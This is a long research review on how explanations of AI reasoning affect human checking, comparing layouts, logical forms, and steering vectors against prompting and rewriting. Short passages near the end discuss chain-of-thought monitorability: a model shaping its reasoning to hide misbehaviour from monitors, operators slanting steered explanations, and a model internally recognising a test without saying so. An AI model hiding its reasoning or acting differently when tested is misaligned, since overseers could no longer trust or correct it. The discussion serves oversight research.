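Ordinary text did worst in this study, whereas plain steps did best for Lim and colleagues. The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote. Schröppel did both and found no improvement in checking. Together, the studies suggest that structure helps when it makes existing steps easier to find, but may not when it adds text to read. Three studies with different tasks and readers aren't enough to establish that. The distinction matters for steering because steering changes what a model writes and can't add colours or buttons.

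### When readers can't check the answer themselves

Most people can check school maths with a little effort. The problem is harder when they can't. Palod and colleagues gave people with a school education maths, physics and chemistry questions from a competitive engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers, and the other four groups, of about the same size, each saw a different kind of explanation as well. The reported scores imply these acceptance rates:

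| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, which seems to understate how informative the raw trace was. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. The description fits the one-sided explanation a little better. Only the arguments for and against made people noticeably less likely to accept a wrong answer. Each group made fewer than 200 judgements, though, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

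The raw trace and the arguments for and against both led to 60.4% overall accuracy, compared with 53.8% for the answer alone, but the remaining mistakes differed. If approving a bad expense claim costs far more than querying a good one, the auditor should prefer the arguments for and against.

People rated the raw traces and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Here they undervalued a text that had helped them, or at least hadn't hurt. Ratings can be too low or too high, so researchers can't correct them by marking down whatever people like.

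### Why preference, understanding and checking come apart

One reason is that a reader doesn't know which mistakes she has missed. If the auditor reads a tidy plan and overlooks a wrong cap, the explanation will seem clear and she may rate it highly. She may remember a rambling trace as hard work, even if it made her stop and find the same mistake. Her ratings measure how easily she could read the text, and that ease may be partly why she missed the mistake.

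A plan helps her know what comes next, but it doesn't show that the next step is correct. It can also give her more to check. In the plan-then-solve version of the hotel example, she has to check the plan, the arithmetic, and whether the solution follows the plan. She might wrongly object to any of the extra statements, which could explain some of the false alarms in planned and subdivided solutions.

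Readers also check in different ways. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find mistakes in a trace. One first checked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked at the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. A layout that helps the first could hinder the third. Several complained that the trace was too long, and four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked steps against web searches or their own knowledge, which no layout can supply.

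A reader can also understand an argument without understanding how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) points out that readers may think one step depended on another when it didn't, or miss a dependence that was there. If the expense model states the hotel cap and then refuses the claim, the auditor will naturally assume the cap led to the refusal. A clearer layout would strengthen that impression whether or not it was true.

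For these reasons, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) argues that researchers should evaluate readability, preference, correctness and calibrated trust separately. In a study of their own workspace, Conklin and North plan to report how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, as well as overall accuracy. Studies of steered explanations should do the same, because overall accuracy alone can mislead. If a steering vector made an auditor reject every decision, her accuracy would equal the share of decisions that were bad.

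### What this means for steering

These studies make condition 4 more plausible by showing that presentation affects how easily people can check the same reasoning. They also make the condition harder to meet, because researchers can't establish that steering helps readers by showing that people prefer the steered text, find it clearer or summarise it better. The layout that worked best in Lim and colleagues' study is also the one that "let's think step by step" produces, so steering has little to add on short problems.

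Steering might help more with the long traces of reasoning models. The experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed complained about repetition and changes of direction, and steering can already reduce some of this. Vitenko's vector, for instance, nearly halved the length of a small model's text on school maths problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether people find more mistakes in the shortened traces. They might not, because backtracking can signal that the model is unsure, and some participants in Felder and colleagues' study became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly recheck its work.

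A test would need to use mistakes that steered models make on their own, because planted ones may be too easy to spot. Anyone who checks the multiplication will see that "2 × 150 = 350" is wrong. Steered models can invent a premise instead, as when one called Lionel Messi a basketball player. An invented hotel cap of £100 would be much harder to spot, since every step after it could be correct. Each reader should see a problem only once, with either a steered or an unsteered trace, and both kinds of trace should include right and wrong answers. The researchers should also compare steered traces with unsteered ones of similar length, or they won't know whether readers benefited from the form of the reasoning or just from having less to read.

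## Do deductive, inductive and abductive explanations affect people differently?

The studies of layout don't show whether readers also respond to an explanation's logical form. In two experiments published in 2023, Cau, Hauptmann, Spano and Tintarev compared deductive, inductive and abductive explanations directly. They used classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a few categories, and made the explanations with separate tools; neither experiment used a language model.

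Cau, Spano and Tintarev (2020), in *Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs*, noticed that researchers who tested explanations on people mostly used abductive ones without intending to. In the later experiments, each form was defined by what it leaves the reader to work out. An inductive explanation shows similar cases, and the reader has to find the rule that connects them. An abductive one highlights the parts of the input that mattered, and the reader has to decide which best accounts for the answer. A deductive one gives the relevant features and their link to the answer, so the reader only has to decide whether to believe it.

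| | Handwritten digit | Yelp review | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | The three most similar digits in the training data | The three most similar reviews | A table of three similar past days, with prices, indicators and predictions |
| Abductive | A heat map over the digit | Important words highlighted in the review | Today's indicators, coloured by how strongly they point to a rise or a fall |
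| Deductive | A sentence such as "it is represented as a straight line" | Lists of weighted words for and against each rating | A rule that compares indicators with thresholds |

These definitions are looser than the ones Tan and colleagues gave to language models. A heat map contains no hypotheses to compare. For reviews, the same tool produced the highlighted words and the weighted lists, so the abductive and deductive explanations differed mainly in how they were displayed.

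### Digits and reviews

In the first experiment of *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people identified a handwritten digit and 665 others judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person judged one item and saw the classifier's answer, with either one form of explanation or none. The researchers recorded whether people answered correctly and whether they agreed with the classifier. They also measured the classifier's uncertainty by running it 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, but didn't show it to participants.

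The table shows how much each form of explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with the classifier, compared with no explanation. The values are calculated from the published regression coefficients. Odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing, so doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%.

| | Digits, confident classifier | Digits, unsure classifier | Reviews, confident classifier | Reviews, unsure classifier |
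|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Abductive | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Deductive | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The figures from 1.0 to 1.4 are not significantly different from 1, and all the others are.

Cau and colleagues conclude that inductive explanations were the most persuasive and led to overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from digits that the classifier had confidently misread, where inductive explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of the odds with no explanation. If 80% of people would have been right without an explanation, about 33% would have been right with an inductive one. This is easy to understand if the three examples all belong to the class that the classifier predicted, because someone looking at an ambiguous 7 would then see three 1s that resemble it and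 no 7s.

The conclusion is weaker for reviews, where inductive explanations hardly changed agreement with a confident classifier and no form significantly changed how often people were right. When the classifier was unsure, abductive explanations had the largest estimated effect on both tasks, but it was not significantly larger than the effect of inductive ones.

Abductive explanations made people less likely to agree with the classifier when its confidence was high and more likely to agree when it was low, the opposite of what a designer would usually want. Cau and colleagues couldn't explain this. On digits, abductive explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right, even when the explanations reduced agreement. The researchers had chosen items so that half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so people who agreed less could reject wrong answers as well as right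 ones.

When the classifier was confident, deductive explanations also lowered the odds of identifying a digit correctly to about 0.3 times the odds with no explanation, but they had little effect on overall agreement. The researchers suggest that the written sentences may have been at a disadvantage compared with pictures.

However, each form of explanation appeared with different items. The team chose 24 digits and gave eight to each form, so the result for inductive explanations when the classifier is confident and wrong comes from only two digits, and the result for abductive explanations comes from two others. If the first two happened to look more like the classifier's wrong answer, people would have agreed with it more often whatever the explanation. The reviews have the same problem. The reversal with abductive explanations is less likely to be an accident of which items were chosen,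 because it occurred on both tasks, but the sizes of all these effects are doubtful.

The explanations also did little to reveal when the classifier's predictions were uncertain. Participants recognised only about 22% of these cases on either task. They were also unreliable judges of when they needed help. Of 284 people who were confident about a review that the team had classed as difficult, 211 got it wrong.

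### Stock trading by non-experts

The second experiment is better designed to compare forms, because it randomly assigned explanations to the same set of stock charts. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues analysed 734 decisions by 184 people with little or no trading experience. Each person made up to four decisions to buy or sell, one with each form of explanation and one with none, and earned a bonus for each correct decision. They saw price charts, five indicators, and a classifier's prediction of whether the price would rise over the next week, along with its confidence. That confidence was between 75% and 90% for the confident cases and between 12% and 55% for the others.

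When the classifier was confident, people decided correctly 43.0% of the time with inductive explanations, 52.5% with abductive ones and 50.5% with deductive ones. When it was unsure, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4%. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend showing abductive or deductive explanations when a classifier is confident, and none when it is unsure.

None of these results is much better than chance. Half the advice was wrong by design, so a coin toss would have been right about half the time. There were only about 92 decisions for each form at each level of confidence, and a gap as large as the one between abductive and inductive explanations would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The statistically significant result is that, relative to no explanation, abductive and deductive explanations did better when the classifier was confident than when it was unsure.

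The coefficients and the reported agreement rates imply how often people accepted each kind of advice:

| | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Inductive | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Abductive | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Deductive | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

When the classifier was confident, the abductive explanations seem to have helped people reject wrong advice, while the deductive ones mainly helped them accept right advice. When it was unsure, both kinds made people accept more wrong advice and less right advice. Each figure comes from about 46 decisions, so a gap under about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

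People who saw no explanation accepted confident advice more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Perhaps the charts happened to be misleading in the cases where the confident advice was wrong. If so, abductive and deductive explanations would seem to help people overcome misleading charts, but they might help less with ordinary ones.

Cau and Spano (2025) later wrote, in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, that inductive explanations in the stock experiment caused more overreliance than either of the other forms when the classifier was confident. The overreliance rates were 53% for inductive explanations, 41% for abductive and 54% for deductive, so the figures support the comparison with abductive explanations but not the one with deductive explanations. Inductive explanations also produced less overreliance than no explanation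 in those cases. The strong persuasive effect of examples on digits therefore did not carry over to stocks.

### Why might examples mislead on one task and help on another?

Cau and colleagues suggest that the effort of using an explanation matters. People can quickly see whether two digits look alike, but to compare three past trading days they have to read several indicators for each. The coloured indicators and the rule showed people which part of the data was behind the prediction. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure whether people used the examples or ignored them.

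Ease of comparison can't be the whole explanation, because examples sometimes help people catch errors. Cau and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on nutrition decisions. When the system gave wrong advice, people were right significantly more often with inductive explanations than with deductive ones, even though they reported trusting the system more with deductive ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another contrary result, from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. They compared the effects of examples and highlighted features on two tasks, one using tables of data and the other using text, and only the examples improved people's overall performance.

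The information in the examples may matter more than their logical form. If an auditor sees three refused hotel claims that resemble the current one, she may take the resemblance as a reason to refuse. If one of the three was for £300 a night and the current one is for £140, she can see from the same explanation that the comparison is poor. But a display that only includes cases with the predicted answer won't show her whether equally similar claims were approved.

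Cau and Spano tested explanations on loan applications and found that no kind significantly improved accuracy, by a threshold they had made stricter because they were testing several hypotheses. Each of the 288 participants judged eight applications. Some received advice, which was wrong on three of the eight, along with an explanation. The explanation showed similar applications, the contribution of each feature, or a rule, which correspond roughly to the three forms, or it gave counterfactuals, which list changes to the application that would reverse the prediction. Another group had advice without an explanation, and a control group had no advice.

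Counterfactuals came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.015 against a threshold of 0.01. An exploratory follow-up analysis suggests that they helped people reject wrong advice and made almost no difference when the advice was right. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions, so this may be another case in which the harder explanation was more useful.

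### What carries over to language models?

The experiments tested how readers respond to explanations, so their findings could also apply when a language model replaces a classifier. A few well-chosen cases could make a chatbot's wrong answer persuasive too, and an explanation might help readers when the answer is reliable but harm them when it isn't. The effects will probably differ in size, because a paragraph arguing from past claims is unlike three pictures of digits, and a language model could invent the past claims, whereas the classifiers' examples came from real data.

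The abductive results are the hardest to apply to language models. A language model asked for the best explanation can name several hypotheses and weigh them, which neither a heat map nor a coloured table does. Such an explanation is closer to the arguments for and against an answer that Palod and colleagues tested. Those arguments made people slightly less likely to accept wrong answers. People may therefore have lost trust in confident classifiers because of the highlighting rather than the abduction.

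The classifiers' answers also stayed the same whichever explanation people saw. This helps isolate the effect of form, but it leaves out any mistakes that steering might add.

These results don't show whether the explanations were faithful, because the explanations weren't part of the process that produced the answers. In the digit experiment, a separate network trained on the researchers' descriptions of each digit wrote the deductive sentences. Its sentences matched the classifier's answer 99.95% of the time, so a 7 misread as a 1 would nearly always get a description of a 1. In the stock experiment, the similar days came from the tool that estimated confidence, which had no connection to the prediction model. By contrast, *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) proposes a system for medical diagnosis that generates and tests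 hypotheses before it explains its prediction, so its abductive explanations would describe part of the computation.

More recent experiments with language models have mostly varied the source or subject of an explanation rather than its logical form. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered 48.5% correctly when they saw only a model's prediction, 55.5% with explanations by experts and 72.5% with explanations by a language model. Even with the model's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of its wrong predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that compares explanations of a model's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty, but either kind could be deductive, inductive or abductive.

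Research on deceptive explanations gives one reason to prefer deduction. According to the MIT Media Lab, noticing logically invalid statements could help people tell when an AI system is deceiving them. Invalid steps should be easiest to notice in a deduction, but checking the logic won't expose an invented premise.

### What would a system need to know to choose a form?

No single form was best across these tasks, so one could steer a model toward whichever form suits the reader and the question. Cau and colleagues propose something similar for classifiers. Designers could show examples to persuade people to agree with a classifier that is usually right when it is confident, and abductive explanations to make people more sceptical of one that is often wrong.

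This could raise the number of correct decisions, but it works by making people more or less likely to accept any answer, not by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that examples would make people do worse in the rare cases where an accurate classifier is wrong, which is when a human check is most valuable. A better rule would choose the form that most increases the difference between how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

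To apply that rule, the system would need data on how often its answers are right at a given level of confidence and on what the reader can check. For example, an auditor who has past decisions but not the policy can check more of an inductive explanation than of a deductive one.

It is less clear which facts about the reader would help. Cau and Spano expected explanations to be more useful to people who enjoy demanding mental work, but found no significant difference in accuracy or effort between them and other people. Asking readers what they like may not be enough either. Silva and Schrum (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, compared language explanations, maps of important features and decision trees in a simulated self-driving car. People's preferences and performance both differed significantly across the three types,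 so a system that personalises explanations would have to track both preference and performance.

The best way to compare kinds of explanation may be to record what people decide after seeing each one. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such records to train a model to write explanations that help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. With these explanations, people judged 60.8% of the AI-written texts correctly. None of the five other kinds of explanation tested got them above 50%, including those from a model trained in the same way on decisions by a language model standing in for people. With the original explanations, that stand-in had judged 76.4% of texts correctly while people did little better than chance, perhaps because it could already recognise AI-written text. A provider that used simulated readers to choose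 between deduction and abduction could likewise pick the form that works best for readers who hardly need an explanation.

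## What does steering offer over prompting or rewriting?

None of the reader studies needed steering to produce a chosen layout or form. To meet condition 5, steering has to give the expense auditor something she couldn't get by asking the model or by having someone edit the text afterwards.

### Three ways to get a chosen form

Suppose the auditor wants every decision to be explained by stating a rule and applying it. The provider could ask for this in the prompt, steer the model toward deduction, or let the model reason without steering and have a second model rewrite the trace as a rule and a case.

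| | What it changes | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The computation and the text | Only the ability to type a request | The model ignores the request, or borrows its vocabulary and reasons as before |
| Steering | The computation and the text | Access to activations, examples for building a vector, and a choice of layer and strength | The vector changes only the wording, or damages the text or the answer |
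| Rewriting | Only the text | The original trace and a second model | The new text misreports the original |

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, describe a fourth way, which changes the scores of possible next tokens. They first counted which tokens are unusually common in a given kind of text, such as texts for beginners. As the model wrote, they took the tokens it already rated as likely and raised the scores of those most typical of that kind of text. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o judged 85% of the resulting texts to be at the intended reading level, compared with 37% for a prompt. This comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, because they used a version of Llama that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

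For reasoning, this method would be more useful as an experimental control than as an alternative to steering. It can make "therefore" and "it follows" more common without intervening on the activations. If it raised compliance as much as a steering vector did, the judge might be responding only to vocabulary.

### Why do steering vectors lag behind prompts?

A prompt is a kind of steering, since an instruction changes the model's activations as it writes. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured that change in *Steer Like the LLM*. They had a model respond to a prompt with an instruction, such as to flatter the user. They then ran the model over the same response without the instruction and subtracted the new activations from the original ones at each token, which left the instruction's contribution.

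That contribution was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have gone either way, but small at many other tokens. If a model has just written "The museum was closed because", an instruction to use a rule matters a lot, since the next words could introduce a rule or something else. Halfway through "public holiday", the instruction matters little because the next word is nearly settled. Contrastive activation addition applies the same strength at both points. A strength that suits the first may be too high for the second, which would help explain why strong steering so often damages the text.

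Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z.

Here z is the steering direction, w is a second list of numbers, and w·h measures how far the current state h lies in the direction of w. With α = 1, a token for which w·h + b is 1.2 gets 1.2z added to its activations. If w·h + b is −0.4, the maximum is 0 and nothing changes. In the main version of the method, training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble those of the prompted model. For personality traits, the researchers trained only on coherent responses in which the prompt had worked.

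They tested the method on three traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. A judge scored how strongly the responses showed each trait. The table gives average scores at steering strengths that kept the text about as coherent as prompted text.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
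| Trained vector, token-by-token strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, token-by-token strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The usual kind of vector did far worse than a prompt, while the token-by-token method at all layers did slightly better than a prompt. Varying the strength token by token explains only part of the improvement over the usual vector. It raised the average from 52 to 67 when the researchers steered one layer, but made almost no difference when they steered all of them. Training the vectors to imitate a prompt and using them at every layer contributed more.

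On a broader test with 500 concepts, scored from 0 to 2, the full method beat prompting 0.87 to 0.73 in a small Gemma 2 model and 1.12 to 1.08 in a larger one. Average-difference vectors scored 0.18 and 0.32 in the same two models. In the small model, the full method achieved some of its gain by making answers less relevant to the question.

Formatting instructions were harder. Across four models, prompting succeeded 62 to 86% of the time and the best token-by-token version of steering 61 to 72%. Prompting did better on three of the four models. One reason is that some instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" can't convey. Excluding those instructions, steering did better on three of the four.

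Combining steering with prompting worked best. When Heyman and Vandeputte added token-by-token steering at one layer to a prompt, success rose from 72.5% to 89.8% in one model and from 61.8% to 85.5% in another. The text became less coherent in all four models, though only slightly in one. This is the closest parallel to the experiment by Tan and colleagues, who also steered a model that already had an instruction.

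Nobody seems to have tried the method on the form of a chain of thought. It learns from successful prompts, so prompting must work at least some of the time. It does, since the models that Tan and colleagues tested occasionally followed even an unsuitable instruction. But a vector that imitates prompted responses would also reproduce their faults. If a prompted model uses the phrase "most probable hypothesis" while deducing its answer, as in the Missoula case, the steered model may do the same.

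Steering that imitates a prompted model eases the worry that steering puts a model into states it never otherwise reaches. In the later layers of Llama 3.2 3B, this kind of steering toward flattery brought activations closer to those of the prompted model than a differently worded flattery prompt did. An ordinary steering vector applied at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, although later layers partly corrected this.

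### Exact instructions and shorter reasoning

Steering did much worse in a larger comparison, *RealControlBench*. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for five simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase or using no commas, and used them to steer three models on new questions without giving any instruction. The best vectors succeeded 39% of the time in Qwen3 8B, 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B, while prompts succeeded 90 to 96% of the time. No steering method ever got a model to end its response with the sentence "Hope this helps!"

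Cai and colleagues tested established methods, not the token-by-token one, so their results don't count against it. There is also little reason to expect a single direction to produce an exact closing sentence, which requires particular tokens in a particular order. Deduction can be expressed in many more ways. But part of the auditor's request is also exact. A vector might make the model cite a rule, but only a prompt can tell it to cite section 4 of the hotel policy.

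They also tried to shorten the models' reasoning on maths problems. Asking for shorter reasoning cut its length by 30 to 42% and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. In Qwen and Gemma, no steering vector cut the length by more than about 3%. In Llama, the most effective vector cut it by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%.

Vitenko's vector shortened a small Qwen3 model's reasoning on school maths far more than Cai and colleagues' vector did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The problems were easier, which may account for some of the difference. Vitenko's vector also targeted one habit, the doubt that starts a new round of checking, whereas Cai and colleagues made theirs by comparing long and short solutions, which can differ in many ways. A vector for "deduction" made from whole arguments could also capture other differences between them.

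Prompts can lower accuracy even when they are meant to improve it. When Cai and colleagues prompted the models to reason better about maths, accuracy fell by about 2 points in two of the three models. The best steering vectors raised it by 0.7 to 3.2 points, or two to nine of the 280 test problems. Condition 5 requires any loss of accuracy from steering to be acceptable, and the fair comparison is with the loss a prompt would have caused.

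### Prompts work less well on reasoning

The instructions just described, except those about maths, concerned the model's answers. Reasoning models are much worse at following instructions about their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) measured this with a set of tests called CoT-Control, which adds an instruction about the reasoning to an existing problem. When told to avoid a certain word, such as "chromosome" in a genetics problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time.

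OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often. Compliance fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In one small Olmo model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

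A strict test can make partial control look like no control. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of avoiding "chromosome" in each sentence. Its chance of avoiding the word over 100 sentences is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The instruction might have changed the text a good deal, but the model would still usually fail the test. Choosing a form of inference may be easier, because one stray remark doesn't stop an argument from being a deduction. So these figures don't show how often a reasoning model would deduce when asked to, though they agree with the lower compliance Tan and colleagues found when Qwen's thinking mode was on.

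Steering could help here because it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction. This advantage may not last if models get better at following such instructions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested several models on eight instructions about their reasoning, with partial credit. Qwen3 32B scored 8%, but GLM-5.2, a much larger and newer model, scored 50% with the instruction alone.

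### Does control by the operator carry the same risk?

OpenAI considers it good for oversight that models often fail to follow instructions about how to reason. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to hide misbehaviour from the people or software monitoring it. This is a drawback of prompting, which would work best on the models whose reasoning we could trust least.

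Steering could avoid this because the operator shapes the reasoning. The model doesn't need to be able to control its own reasoning, and its weights are the same when the operator removes the vector. The risk then comes from the operator instead of the model. A company could use steering to make its explanations look more orderly than its decisions were, and an auditor couldn't detect this by reading them. She would need to know whether steering was on, what it was for, and what the model writes without it. A company can slant a rewritten explanation too, but someone can still compare it with the original. Steering leaves no original to compare against, because running the model without it produces a different run.

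An honest operator could also remove useful evidence by accident. Van Deventer and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about when this is likely. Across 12 models, they used rank correlations to compare how well each model followed instructions about its reasoning with how much a second model could learn from that reasoning. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two rankings of the models agree.

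In one test, the second model had to work out which theorems the first had used in physics problems. Models that were better at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be easier to read (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at leaving things out tended to be harder to read (−0.55 and −0.37). With 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the negative ones could be due to chance. The pattern was weaker or absent in most other tests.

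If the study's finding holds up, steering a model to state its rule should be safer for oversight than steering it to omit digressions. But the study compared models' own abilities and didn't test whether a model's reasoning stays readable when someone else controls it.

### What a rewrite can change

Rewriting can't make the answer worse, because the model has already given it. It is an obvious choice for layout, since a second model can number the steps or move the conclusion to the top without changing what the argument relies on.

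Rewriting can't change the form of an inference without misreporting the model's reasoning. Suppose the model concluded that the museum was closed because its car park was empty. To turn this into a deduction, the rewriter needs a general rule, and the trace doesn't contain one. It could write that the car park is empty only when the museum is closed, but the model never claimed this, and it is false because roadworks can also empty the car park. Or it could add a rule about public holidays, which had nothing to do with the model's answer. In both cases the argument looks stronger than the one the model made. A prompt or a steering vector can lead the model to reason from a rule in the first place, so the resulting deduction might accurately report its reasoning. This is steering's clearest advantage over rewriting, though prompting shares it.

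Rewriting the layout can also hide the model's mistakes. If the model misread the £150 cap as £105, a rewriter with access to the policy might silently correct the figure, and the auditor would lose the one clue that the decision was wrong. Readers can check for this if the display lets them open the original text, as Felder and Miller's does, but then they have to read the long trace that the rewrite was supposed to spare them.

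### Who could use each method?

Users of the leading commercial models can't choose freely among these methods. Palod and colleagues note that these users seem to see only a summary of the chain of thought, which is already a rewrite. They can ask for another form in the prompt or have the summary rewritten again, but they can't see the original trace.

Only providers and people who run a model with downloadable weights can steer it. API access isn't enough. Van Deventer and colleagues used GLM-5.2 through an API and couldn't get even the probabilities of its reasoning tokens, let alone its activations.

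A provider that hides the trace and shows a summary would also have to preserve the steered form in the summary. Otherwise the model might deduce its answer from the hotel policy, but the auditor would read a loose paragraph about expenses. A summariser that always writes tidy deductions would be more worrying, because it would produce them however the model had reasoned.

### Translating activations into text

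Researchers who want to know what produced an answer could leave the written reasoning alone and describe the model's activations in words. The natural language autoencoders that Vitenko adapted for steering were made for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports using them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In the expense case, a description might mention the note about the careless employee when the chain of thought did not.

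Training rewards these descriptions if a second model can rebuild the activations from them, but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative over training, and checked their main findings by other methods. But a fluent description could be wrong, and even a correct one would show only that the activations represented the note, not that the note affected the decision.

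Other tools give shorter readings. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one that shows which concepts a model represents at each layer. They report that it finds unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is investing in this kind of work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model by inspecting its activations.

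Part of the motivation is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a well-formed chain of thought will explain less of how the model reaches its answer, whether the form comes from a prompt, a steering vector or a rewrite.

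The auditor would still need an explanation, because she wants an argument that she can compare with the policy. Descriptions of activations would instead give her separate text for each of several hundred tokens. The provider could get more use from them, by checking whether a model steered toward deduction represents the hotel cap before it decides or only when it writes the explanation.

### When would steering be worth it?

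Steering adds little when a prompt already produces the wanted layout. Schröppel got tagged, self-contained steps from Llama 3.3 70B by asking for them, with no loss of accuracy. Steering could help more with reasoning models, which mostly don't follow such requests, but so far it has helped only a little. Even with the vector that abhayesian trained, the model broke most formatting instructions, and retraining worked about as well as steering.

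Rewriting isn't a real alternative for changing the form of inference, so the choice is between a prompt alone and a prompt with steering. Tan and colleagues compared the two on small open models and found that steering improved compliance, although accuracy fell in some of their tests. A harder test would compare steering with a better prompt, such as one with worked examples of the requested form, since trying such a prompt is much easier than building a steering vector.

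Condition 5 is therefore met only in part. Steering can make some models follow an instruction about form more often than the instruction alone does, but it also reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the model, the form and the strength of the steering. There is no comparable evidence that steering gives readers a better explanation than a good prompt does. A provider that wants the model to cite the hotel policy should first ask it to, and consider steering if the model keeps reasoning some other way.
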